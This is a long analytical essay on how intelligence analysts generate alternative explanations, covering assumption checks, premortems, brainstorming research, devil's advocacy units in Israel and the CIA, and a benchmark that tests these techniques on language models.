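Other facts came out only afterwards. Saddam ordered the destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991, and the head of the Iraq Survey Group believed that only six or seven senior officials knew of his decision to halt the programmes. In December 2002, his military leaders were surprised to learn that Iraq had no such weapons. Some senior officials still believed Iraq had them when the war began in March 2003. American analysts could have listed "Saddam might have destroyed his stocks" as a possibility, but they could realistically have collected little evidence to confirm it.

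An assumption can also affect the evidence before any analyst weighs it. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had kept no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to treat reports like these as disinformation. Collectors often worked from requests meant to confirm the prevailing view. According to a review on the CIA's website, the analysis also relied heavily on information from before late 1998. An analyst who challenged the assumptions in 2002 would have had to use evidence that those assumptions had helped shape.

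Sometimes the question itself contains an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because it assumes the weapons exist. Its remedies include rewording the question, asking the opposite and asking "why?" repeatedly. The primer estimates that this takes five to ten minutes with practice. It is probably the quickest way to check assumptions, although analysts may not feel free to change a question their superior has asked.

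This is a good case for the check, but the people who made it already knew which assumptions were false. An analyst in 2002 might have listed dozens of assumptions, most of them true. Artner and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on structured techniques in 2016, cite no controlled experiment on the key assumptions check, even though they count it among the most common techniques. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeat the Oklahoma group's task of guessing students' majors, ask half the participants to write down and challenge their assumptions, and compare how often each half's lists included the true major.

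### Working backwards from an outcome

High-impact/low-probability analysis and what-if analysis both ask how an unlikely event could come about, but only what-if analysis supposes that it has already happened. Analysts using what-if analysis also identify signs that would show events moving toward that outcome. Supposing that the event has happened lets them postpone arguing about whether it is likely, which might otherwise take up the whole meeting in a sceptical office.

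Applied to Iraq in 2002, the exercise might have begun by supposing that it was 2004 and that American troops had searched the whole country and found no weapons. Analysts would then have had to explain why. Saddam might have destroyed the weapons to escape sanctions, moved them abroad or let them decay, or his subordinates might have lied to him about having any. These explanations could also have applied in 2002, so the analysts could have used them in their work on the estimate. But the opening supposition would have been hard to think of for anyone who was sure that the troops would find weapons.

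The premortem applies the same idea to plans. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) asks a team to assume that its project has failed and to explain why. The leader briefs everyone on the plan, then announces that the project has been a disaster. Each person works alone to write down every reason they can think of. The members then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

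Klein contrasts the premortem with an ordinary critique, in which people ask what might go wrong instead of what did go wrong. But part of the benefit may come from giving people permission to speak. In one of his examples, a team was developing algorithms for military planners. A member who had kept quiet until the premortem said the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise brought out what a colleague already knew, which is different from producing a new idea. In an agency where nobody dares to write that Saddam might have disarmed, getting people to share what they know could be more important than helping them think of something new.

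There is some evidence that the direction of reasoning matters in itself. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* compared people who estimated the probability of an effect from its cause with people who estimated the probability of a cause from its effect. Medical professionals answered questions about mental illness, and undergraduates answered questions about people's goals and actions, among other things. People neglected alternative causes when they reasoned forwards but not when they reasoned backwards. This supports starting from the outcome, but analysts in the aluminium tubes case were already reasoning backwards, from a purchase to its purpose, and most agencies still put aside the evidence for rockets. The experiments also measured probability judgments, so they do not show whether anyone thought of a less obvious cause.

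### Does imagining failure produce better reasons?

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30% from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that the study found that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins compares this claim with the original research and finds that the word "correctly" does not belong. Participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

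The gain is also fairly small in absolute terms. For the students in Tom Mehle's car experiment, a 30% increase would have meant about one extra cause per problem. That cause could be the right one, but the Oklahoma group found that a longer list is not always much more likely to include the true answer. An increase in the number of reasons is therefore weak evidence for the technique.

The first direct test of the premortem measured confidence. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five approaches. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence in it by about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. This drop could be useful for overconfident planners. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the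 premortem group. The later rise is harder to interpret, because people might regain confidence by fixing the plan or merely by feeling that they had dealt with its problems. Neither result shows that the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, comes closer to testing generation. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. The scenario came from a real project whose managers had missed some serious risks, so the experimenters could check whether the teams found them. Premortem teams were more successful at identifying those risks. They also found more risks that a panel of senior faculty, judging the lists blind, rated as both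 creative and plausible.

This is the best evidence in the group, since it measured whether teams found what an actual project had overlooked. But it comes from one scenario and, judging by the team sizes, only about 17 to 25 teams. The comparison with brainstorming may also overstate the premortem's advantage. In Klein's version, people write their reasons alone before sharing them, and writing alone produced better lists than discussion in the Oklahoma experiments. A fairer comparison would have both sets of teams write alone first, with only one set imagining failure.

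### Considering the opposite, or any alternative

Analysts can question a belief without imagining a disaster, by asking how the opposite could be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments. One examined how people assess new evidence on social issues they already have opinions about. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for what they expect to find. In both, the researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite more noticeable.

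In both experiments, some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than this instruction did. The result supports Heuer's view that analysts need a procedure more than a warning, since even a direct request for fairness doesn't tell people what steps to take. It is weaker evidence that the technique helps people generate new explanations, because the opposite of a belief is available as soon as someone states the belief, and the experiments measured how people then treated the evidence.

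The answers to many intelligence questions have no single opposite. If an analyst believes that a country has stopped testing missiles because of a fuel shortage, "it is not because of a fuel shortage" does not give the analyst another cause to investigate. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative, not only the opposite, would reduce bias. In three experiments, they asked people to explain hypothetical outcomes of an event. In such a task, a participant might explain why one team wins a tournament, and then why a different team does. Their results supported the idea that explaining one plausible alternative leads people to consider several others, which makes their judgments less biased.

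This is encouraging for analysts, who could start with whatever alternative came to mind and let it lead to others. However, researchers running experiments of this type usually infer from changes in people's final judgments that they considered further alternatives. They seldom ask people to list those alternatives, so they cannot tell whether the true one was among them. It also matters that the alternative is plausible. When psychologists added obviously weak alternatives to a list, people often judged the leading one more likely, apparently because its evidence looked stronger by contrast. The effect appeared in verbal ratings and bets, but not in numerical estimates. An analyst who adds weak hypotheses to satisfy a reviewer could therefore become more confident in the leading one.

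### When scenarios make forecasts worse

The unpacking effect is a problem for what-if analysis, in which analysts spend hours explaining an event they consider improbable. In a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, and unpacking is a likely reason.

According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may have to face, not to make predictions. This is a fair objection to using Tetlock's result to judge whether scenarios help analysts think of new explanations. His experiments measured only probability estimates, and an exercise could make those less accurate while still giving analysts an explanation they had missed.

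The reply does not remove the problem, because analysts who write scenarios still have to say how likely things are, and policymakers who read a vivid scenario will form their own view of its likelihood even if no one presents it as a forecast. One precaution would be to have colleagues who took no part in the exercise assign probabilities to all the listed outcomes and a catch-all, with the total fixed at 100%. Adding scenarios would then not raise the total, although a vivid scenario could still be given too high a probability.

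## Do brainstorming and systematic listing produce more explanations?

Assumption checks and premortems examine a judgment that someone already holds. Analysts use brainstorming, and the lists and grids that intelligence trainers teach alongside it, to collect as many explanations as they can before weighing any. Psychologists have tested brainstorming on people since the 1950s. Researchers have studied the lists and grids much less, although some recently had language models use a set of such techniques.

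### How a structured session runs

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularised brainstorming. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on what others say and criticise nothing. In 1957 he claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

The CIA's handbook describes brainstorming as a largely silent exercise. The leader writes the question on a board in one sentence and hands out sticky notes. People write their answers in a few words and put the notes on a wall for everyone to see. They usually run out of ideas once the obvious ones are up, and the handbook advises waiting through two or three such pauses because less conventional ideas tend to follow. The group then moves the notes into clusters, still without speaking, and names each cluster. The members discuss their findings only after this, and vote on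 what deserves more work.

The Defense Intelligence Agency allows more talk. It recommends five to seven people with different backgrounds and asks each to write down at least one idea before discussion starts. They then voice ideas for 45 to 60 minutes, or until ideas slow down, take a break and hold two more sessions. A facilitator dealing with strong personalities can switch from talking to written notes. Afterwards the group sorts the ideas by theme and chooses which to pursue, and the members review the choices alone. The agency warns that a single negative comment or gesture can silence people. It also warns that analysts think much faster than they speak, so those waiting their turn may forget an idea or become frustrated.

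Both versions end by cutting the list down, which can discard many of the explanations the group has gained. Suppose five analysts each independently have a 20% chance of thinking of the true explanation. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them thinks of it, but only a 26% chance that it stays on the list if the group keeps only explanations that at least two people came up with. A vote is less strict, but it still favours ideas that several people already find plausible. Both agencies tell groups to look again at notes that fit no cluster, which is a partial safeguard.

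### Three ways to fill a list

Heuer and Pherson describe three methods for generating hypotheses in their textbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. The most basic, "simple hypotheses", is close to brainstorming. Each member of a group writes up to three explanations on a card. The leader collects the cards, merges duplicates and groups similar explanations. The members then add more explanations by restating the problem or considering the opposite. Finally, they make each explanation more specific by asking who, what, how, when, where and why.

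The quadrant method suits questions where two forces seem to matter most. For the country in section 1 that stopped testing missiles, these might be its fuel shortage and its leaders' desire for talks. Each force can be low or high, which gives four combinations, and analysts write the explanation that best fits each one. Three are easy to fill here, because a shortage, a desire for talks or both would explain the halt. In the fourth, the country has plenty of fuel and its leaders have no interest in talks, so analysts have to find another reason.

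The Multiple Hypotheses Generator is the most systematic of the three. Analysts break an event, or their leading explanation of it, into components such as who, what and why. They list alternatives for each component, write out every combination and discard those that make no sense. They score the rest for credibility from 1 to 5 and keep the best few for further analysis. The technique remedies a weakness of the key assumptions check, in which analysts can drop a doubtful assumption without replacing it. Analysts could apply the technique to any actor with unclear aims, including an AI system.

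Applied to the missile halt, the generator might start with three answers to each of three questions:

- Who decided: the country's leader, its generals or a foreign ally.
- What happened: testing has paused, moved to a hidden site or ended for good.
- Why: fuel is short, somebody wants to make a diplomatic gesture, or the missile has a design fault.

Three answers to each question give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The table shows which ones survive a first pruning.

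| What happened, and why | Leader decided | Generals decided | Ally decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused, fuel is short | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Paused, diplomatic gesture | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| Paused, design fault | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Moved, fuel is short | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Moved, diplomatic gesture | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| Moved, design fault | Keep | Keep | Discard |
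| Ended, fuel is short | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Ended, diplomatic gesture | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| Ended, design fault | Keep | Keep | Discard |

The analysts eliminate six combinations because moving the tests would not save fuel and a temporary shortage is a poor reason to end a programme permanently. They eliminate six more because generals seldom make diplomatic gestures and an ally is unlikely to intervene over a design fault. That leaves 15 to score.

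One of the surviving combinations pairs a diplomatic gesture with moving the tests to a hidden site. This makes sense if the halt is a pretence and the leader hopes to win concessions while testing continues elsewhere. The generator is most useful in cases like this, because few people would combine those two answers unprompted. But a hurried analyst would strike the combination out, because moving the tests seems to defeat the purpose of the gesture, and could easily discard the true explanation in a few seconds.

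The grid's 27 combinations come from only nine ideas, all of which the analysts had to think of themselves. If nobody thinks of a hidden site, the grid lacks the nine combinations that include one. Adding components makes the explanations more specific but also gives analysts more chances to omit part of the true one. If each component has an independent 80% chance of including the true answer, a grid with three components has a 51% chance of containing the complete true explanation, and a grid with five has a 33% chance.

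The choice of questions also excludes some explanations. Because one question is who decided on the halt, the grid has no place for a halt that nobody chose, such as one caused by an explosion that wrecked the launch pad. It also allows only one reason at a time, although a leader who is short of fuel might well present the halt as a gesture. The grid omits "how" and "when" too, and adding them with three answers each would give 243 combinations, more than most teams would read with care. An analyst could add a row for accidents once somebody mentioned them, but nothing in the procedure would prompt anyone to mention them.

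### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

The first test of Osborn's claim about groups contradicted it. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block asked people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once, to make what psychologists call a nominal group. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

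Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Germany to find out why. One possibility was free riding, in which group members make less effort because nobody will measure their individual contributions. Another was that people fear what others will think of their ideas. The third was production blocking, in which people have to wait because only one person can speak at a time.

In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four that talked together produced 24 ideas on average when they expected the researchers to judge the group as a whole, and 32 when they expected to be judged individually. For four boys working alone, the pooled totals were 65 and 84. Free riding therefore reduced the number of ideas, but much less than talking did. The pooled lists also contained more good ideas, about 6 to 13 compared with 2 or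 3 for the groups that talked, and the average quality was about the same.

The evidence on fear of judgment was mixed. In the second experiment, students working alone produced far fewer ideas when they thought that judges were listening behind a mirror or that their classmates would see a recording. On how to improve life in the suburbs, for example, they averaged 63 ideas without an audience, 37 when they expected classmates to watch and 31 with judges. But in the third experiment, adding such an audience did not significantly close the gap between real and nominal groups. Fear of judgment can therefore reduce the number of ideas without being the main reason groups do badly. It may matter more in an agency, where a superior might read the notes on the wall, than among students who will never meet the judges.

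The fourth experiment isolated the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some worked in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group of four was speaking, and the researchers told some of these students to speak only when all the lights were off.

| Where the four people were | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Different ideas |
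|---|---|---|---|
| Around a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms without lights | No | No | 106 |

Waiting for a turn to speak cut the number of ideas by about half, even when people could not hear each other, so distraction by other people's ideas or embarrassment in front of them is unlikely to be the cause. The groups also had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session at the table. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding an idea until their turn cannot develop the next one.

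Each row of the table is based on only three sets of four people, so the exact numbers are rough, but the gap is large and fits the earlier experiments. Osten's *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992) also found that groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later studied the mechanism in *Production blocking and idea generation* by imposing delays on people working at computers. They theorized that people generate ideas by searching through associations in memory, much as the Oklahoma group thought people generate hypotheses, and that such a search is easy to interrupt. Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a review of structured techniques, likewise concluded that face-to-face work lowers creativity.

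All of these experiments asked for proposals, such as ways to reduce unemployment, and nobody could say which was correct. A missile halt, by contrast, may have only one true explanation. The Oklahoma experiments did measure the chance of listing the right answer, and there too people did better working separately than talking together.

The Oklahoma figures also show how much people's ideas overlap. One person had a 33.5% chance of listing the right major. If four people's chances had been independent, their pooled lists would have contained it about 80% of the time, not 54%. Part of the shortfall is because some problems were harder for everyone, but people with similar experience probably also think of the same things. Four analysts from one office may therefore add little to each other's lists, which is a reason to follow the Defense Intelligence Agency's advice about mixing backgrounds.

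### Writing instead of talking

If waiting is the problem, groups can avoid it by writing. The Psychologist describes a method called brainwriting, in which four people sit together and silently write ideas on slips of paper. They pass the slips around, read the others' ideas and add their own. Once a slip holds four ideas, it goes to the middle of the table for everyone to see. After up to 25 rounds, the members go to the corners of the room and recall as many ideas as they can, which encourages them to pay attention while reading. They then spend 15 minutes alone trying to think of more.

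In 2000, Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang tried the method on students, and their groups invented more new uses for a paper clip than the same number of students working alone. This suggests that reading other people's ideas can help, beyond removing the harm done by talking. But Stroebe and Diehl reviewed remedies for blocking and concluded that even the most successful had raised groups only to the level their members would have reached alone. They also described an "illusion of group effectivity", which helps explain why people still believe that group discussion is a good way to generate ideas.

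Nothing in this research suggests that analysts should generate explanations by talking. The CIA's silent notes should avoid most of the blocking while still letting people see each other's ideas. The Defense Intelligence Agency asks for one written idea before discussion, which is probably too few. A team could instead have everyone write until they run out of ideas. Discussion would still be useful afterwards for combining explanations and spotting gaps, but the experiments on the number of ideas did not test how well groups do that.

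Reading other people's ideas may also bias a person's own. In the "area X" experiment, people who heard an unusual suggestion produced lists that leaned towards it. A striking note on the wall could have the same effect on a whole team. Writing alone first reduces that risk because each person puts down some ideas before seeing anyone else's.

### Counting hypotheses in a Baghdad game

Few researchers have counted the hypotheses that people produce while using an intelligence technique. *A game-based experimental protocol for identifying and overcoming judgment biases* (Kretz, Simpson and Graham, 2012) describes a pilot game built for this sort of research. PsyPost's *Games may help train analysts to overcome bias* (2012) reports that the players were 27 engineers at the defence company Raytheon, none trained in intelligence work. They read messages, intercepted phone calls and reports about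 insurgents in a poor area of Baghdad. After each attack, they judged who was responsible and why.

The engineers worked in three groups of nine. The first mapped the relationships between people, which analysts call link analysis. The second extracted pieces of information and weighed their importance. The third used competing hypotheses, as in ACH. According to Donald Kretz, the third group significantly outperformed the others at identifying the perpetrators and the intended targets.

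Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) summarise this study and a 2013 follow-up less favourably in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They report that people using ACH did not consistently generate more hypotheses than the others, and were not consistently more likely to choose one that the evidence as a whole supported. Both accounts could be accurate if ACH helped on some questions and not on others. With nine people using each technique, chance could also produce an advantage on one measure and not on another.

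Dhami and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the comparison. Neither of the other two techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses, some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it, and nobody checked whether the ACH group followed the steps correctly. The result is still plausible. Analysts using ACH begin by listing the possible hypotheses, but the technique doesn't include a new way to find them, so there is little reason to expect longer lists.

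### Giving the techniques to language models

Language models make larger experiments possible, because researchers can give a model the same case with and without a technique. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before the Action* with HypoArena, a set of 988 cases. They built the cases from finished documents, including research papers, accident investigations and engineers' accounts of computer failures. They used a language model to remove the conclusions and keep the facts, so that each case resembled what someone would know before explaining what had happened. Experts checked 60 of the cases and passed 92% of them.

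Fifteen models each worked on the cases in two ways. In one, the model read the case and wrote its hypotheses directly. In the other, it could choose from a library of 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's textbook and apply several in sequence. The library included brainstorming, an assumptions check, ACH, devil's advocacy, a premortem and what-if analysis. It also included morphological analysis, which, like the Multiple Hypotheses Generator, enumerates combinations of three to five dimensions.

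Another language model then compared two sets of hypotheses for the same case and chose the better one. The researchers turned these choices into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. The techniques raised the rating of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. These changes are large, since only about 360 points separated the best model from the worst without the techniques. The change in a model's rating was almost unrelated to its rating without the techniques (the rank correlation was −0.10). Across all 15 models, the average change in the published ratings was about zero.

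That average combines two kinds of task with different results. The researchers asked for a single hypothesis in the scientific cases but let models submit any number in the cases on company finances, computer failures and accidents. The table gives the change in rating for seven of the models and the average for all 15, calculated from the ratings for each field.

| Model | One hypothesis | Several hypotheses | Overall |
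|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | +33 | +144 | +88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | +10 | +42 | +26 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | −34 | +72 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | +4 | +11 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −11 | +24 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | −54 | −34 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −101 | −15 | −58 |
| Average of all 15 models | −25 | +25 | 0 |

The techniques lowered the ratings of 12 models on tasks that called for one hypothesis and raised the ratings of 11 on tasks that allowed several. The second kind of task is closer to intelligence work, so the result is more favourable than the overall average suggests. But higher ratings don't necessarily mean longer or broader lists. For the financial cases, Zhong and colleagues also published the judge's marks, out of five, for how many distinct directions each list covered. The techniques raised this mark for four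 models, lowered it for nine and left two unchanged, and every change was smaller than 0.2. Kimi K2.5 gained more than 200 rating points on these cases although its breadth mark fell slightly. Its insight mark rose, so the judge may have preferred better hypotheses to more of them.

### How a technique can shorten the list

Zhong and colleagues also read records of the models' work and noticed a pattern they call candidate compression. Some models, especially when using the techniques, explored several plausible explanations in intermediate steps but submitted only a narrow set.

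The researchers present this as a possible cause of failure in several of the records they read, but they did not measure how common it was. The library's design makes it plausible, though. ACH ranks hypotheses, and even the brainstorming technique ends by narrowing its list. A model that works through several such steps could discard a hypothesis at any of them, and people who vote on sticky notes run the same risk. A simple precaution for both would be to attach the full list to the final one, so readers could see what was removed.

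### What the judge could not know

HypoArena's judge compared the two sets on qualities such as grounding in the evidence, insight, breadth and usefulness for further investigation, not on whether a model named the true cause. The judge was also told to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones, and to count naming things absent from the case as speculation. These rules are sensible for a finished report. At this stage, though, analysts need explanations that the available evidence barely points to, such as a hidden test site, and the rules could penalise a technique for suggesting them.

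For each case, Zhong and colleagues included an anonymous reference set of hypotheses, derived from the original document, among the sets to be rated. Without the techniques, three of the models received higher ratings than this reference. That doesn't mean they reasoned better than the investigators, because the reference was not a record of the right answer. For the accident cases, the researchers told the model that wrote the reference to find the official cause and then deliberately write hypotheses at a different level of detail or from a different angle.

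The researchers checked the judge against experts, who made 1,500 comparisons of their own in three fields. The judge and the experts ranked the models very similarly overall, although they agreed much less in biomedicine. This supports using the judge to predict what experts prefer. But experts can prefer a wrong explanation, as when everyone in an office finds it convincing. A more direct test would check whether any hypothesis on a model's list matched the official cause, which most of the same accident reports state. The cases already exist, so the test would mostly require a new scoring method.

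An older study, *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that test. It gave models three fictional cases from analyst training, each with a known plot hidden among irrelevant reports. The models mostly summarised the reports and missed the plot, even with software that helped them keep track of evidence. The systems tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The method is more useful than the result because it compares a model's account with a known answer. Anyone repeating it would need new cases, because current models may have read the old ones and their solutions during training.

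The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme called REASON to develop AI software that comments on an analyst's draft. The comments are meant to point to further evidence and identify strengths and weaknesses in the argument. This could help analysts weigh the explanations already in a draft, but it would not necessarily add new ones.

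A language model can also contribute a list, as one more member of a nominal group. It can produce the list with little effort and without waiting for a turn. The list would add most if its omissions differed from the analysts', but that is uncertain when both have learned from the same published accounts of past crises. Analysts should write their own lists before reading the model's, because its suggestions could pull their ideas in the same direction.

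## Does appointing someone to disagree widen a group's thinking?

Analysts from the same office can all miss the same explanation, even when they write their lists of hypotheses separately, because they share much of their experience. Intelligence agencies have therefore tried appointing people to disagree, either as devil's advocates or as one side in a Team A/Team B exercise.

The CIA's handbook recommends devil's advocacy when a single view is strongly held. The advocate sets out that view, with its assumptions and evidence, and picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge. The advocate then looks for weak sources, gaps and signs of deception, gathers evidence for an alternative and presents the findings to the group. If the flaws are serious, the advocate can write a separate paper, which must state the official view and be clearly labeled so that no reader mistakes it for the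 agency's own judgment.

Most of these steps evaluate an explanation the group already has. Gathering evidence for an alternative requires a second explanation, but the procedure includes no method for finding one. In the missile example, an advocate could show that the reports of a fuel shortage were unreliable without thinking of a hidden test site.

### The surprise of 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had watched both armies gather. But its senior analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept". It led the analysts to conclude that the troops were there for exercises or defense.

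American analysts made much the same mistake. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces some of what they wrote ("IC" stands for intelligence community). A CIA report of October 3 passed on a Syrian officer's opinion that his army was massing because it feared an Israeli attack. On the day the war began, a CIA bulletin said that for Syria's president "a military adventure now would be suicidal".

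These analysts had clearly considered war, since they discussed and rejected it, but they seem to have lacked a good reason why Egypt would start a war it could not expect to win outright. President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited success that would break the diplomatic deadlock, and he did not need to defeat Israel to achieve that. The analysts had considered the right event but not the objective that explained it, as happened again with Iraq in 2002.

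An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended a body to challenge Aman's assessments, and Aman set one up. The body is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means "on the contrary", according to All Israel News.

### Fifty years of official disagreement

*Intelligence Supervision* (2024), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reviews a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They write that the unit exists to unsettle Aman's researchers, but researchers who feel attacked may stop including its staff in their discussions. The staff then know less about current events, which makes their criticism easier to dismiss. The staff also struggle to challenge assessments that are worded too vaguely to be clearly wrong.

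The three authors recommend more dialogue with the researchers, and found that the unit was more effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. The unit is therefore weakest under an intelligence chief who dislikes criticism, when Israel might need it most. They also argue that the unit succeeds by creating competition over how to interpret events, whether or not its assessments prove correct. This standard is fair to an advocate who must argue a case he may not believe, but it makes failure hard to detect, because a unit could encourage lively debate for decades without changing any important judgment.

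The best-known case for appointing a devil's advocate comes from the 2006 war in Lebanon, when a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence did not believe that the armed group Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had cited intelligence reports to argue that it did. The article presents this as an example of the advocate making an impact, but it is better evidence that he was right, since the system was still off when the missile hit.

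The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 was a much larger failure of the same kind. Aman's leaders believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the devil's advocate unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes a letter in which he recalls saying so four times in the weeks before the attack. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, then made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting and to the head of military intelligence.

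The officer did more than a devil's advocate strictly has to, because he offered a new explanation of what Hamas wanted. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He wrote his letter in December, after the attack, but he had circulated the notes before it. He may not have foreseen the scale of the attack, since an Israeli news headline quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts".

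*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) shows that he was far from alone. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, and Aman officials dismissed it as aspirational. Border sentries reported people examining the fence with maps, and an intelligence sergeant warned that Hamas had rehearsed the plan. A senior officer replied that her scenario sounded imaginary. No senior leader is known to have requested a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza until early on the morning of the attack, when the military's chief of staff did.

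The unit was also tiny. Hanauer and Connell describe it as one civilian and a few reservists, while All Israel News says it had two officers. Israel has since begun expanding the unit, promoted its head to brigadier general, and extended the unit's authority from Aman's research division to the whole directorate. More staff would let the unit examine more subjects, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have persuaded leaders who were unwilling to believe it.

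### Why a permanent dissenter is easy to ignore

Leaders have reason to discount a dissenter whose job is to dissent. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance of an attack in a given month, and a devil's advocate must argue that an attack is coming whenever the analysts predict quiet. He will argue this whether or not an attack is coming, so the fact that he does is not evidence of one, and the leaders' estimate should stay at 5%.

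Now suppose an ordinary officer speaks up before 60% of attacks but in only 20% of quiet months. By Bayes' rule, the officer's warning should raise the estimate from 5% to about 14%. Leaders can therefore learn something from a sincere warning before they hear any of the reasons for it, but only its reasons can make a compulsory warning persuasive.

People could have checked the Israeli officer's arguments about Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority and should not have ignored them, but busy people often decide what to read by who sent it. An agency with a permanent devil's advocate could reduce this problem by letting the advocate choose which judgments to contest and say how strongly he or she believes the alternative. A warning would then give readers some information, but the advocate would no longer challenge every important judgment.

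### The American version

William Colby, who became director of central intelligence a month before the 1973 war, wanted "an automatic challenge" built into American analysis. In January 1974 his deputy, General Daniel Graham, reported that a member of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and asked how to make the role permanent. Marchio traced the proposal through declassified memos and found that most of the managers and senior officers whom Colby's staff interviewed opposed it.

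Some of them thought analysts would come to treat the role as a performance. They argued that an advocate takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary assessment that the agencies had no grounds to believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume they always are.

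Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted the advocate to help analysts more than to inform policymakers. An outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every daily report could point out anything they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. This role is closer to hypothesis generation than the handbook's procedure is, because the advocate's value comes from seeing the problem differently.

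A compromise proposed in February 1975 would have appointed a senior officer as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. According to the earlier staff study, the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect.

The September 11 attacks overcame that resistance. Two days later the director, George Tenet, ordered a "red cell" that would think unconventionally, and the CIA had one within days. Its papers were meant to provoke thought and did not give the agency's official judgment. In a February 2010 paper, for example, the cell considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers avoid one of the objections from 1974, since nobody should mistake them for the CIA's own position.

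The Red Cell was productive. A March 2003 report on the possible exile of Saddam Hussein is numbered 107, which implies that the unit had produced more than one report a week since it began. It is much harder to tell how often its ideas were both new and correct. Marchio calls the Red Cell a success but offers no measure of that success.

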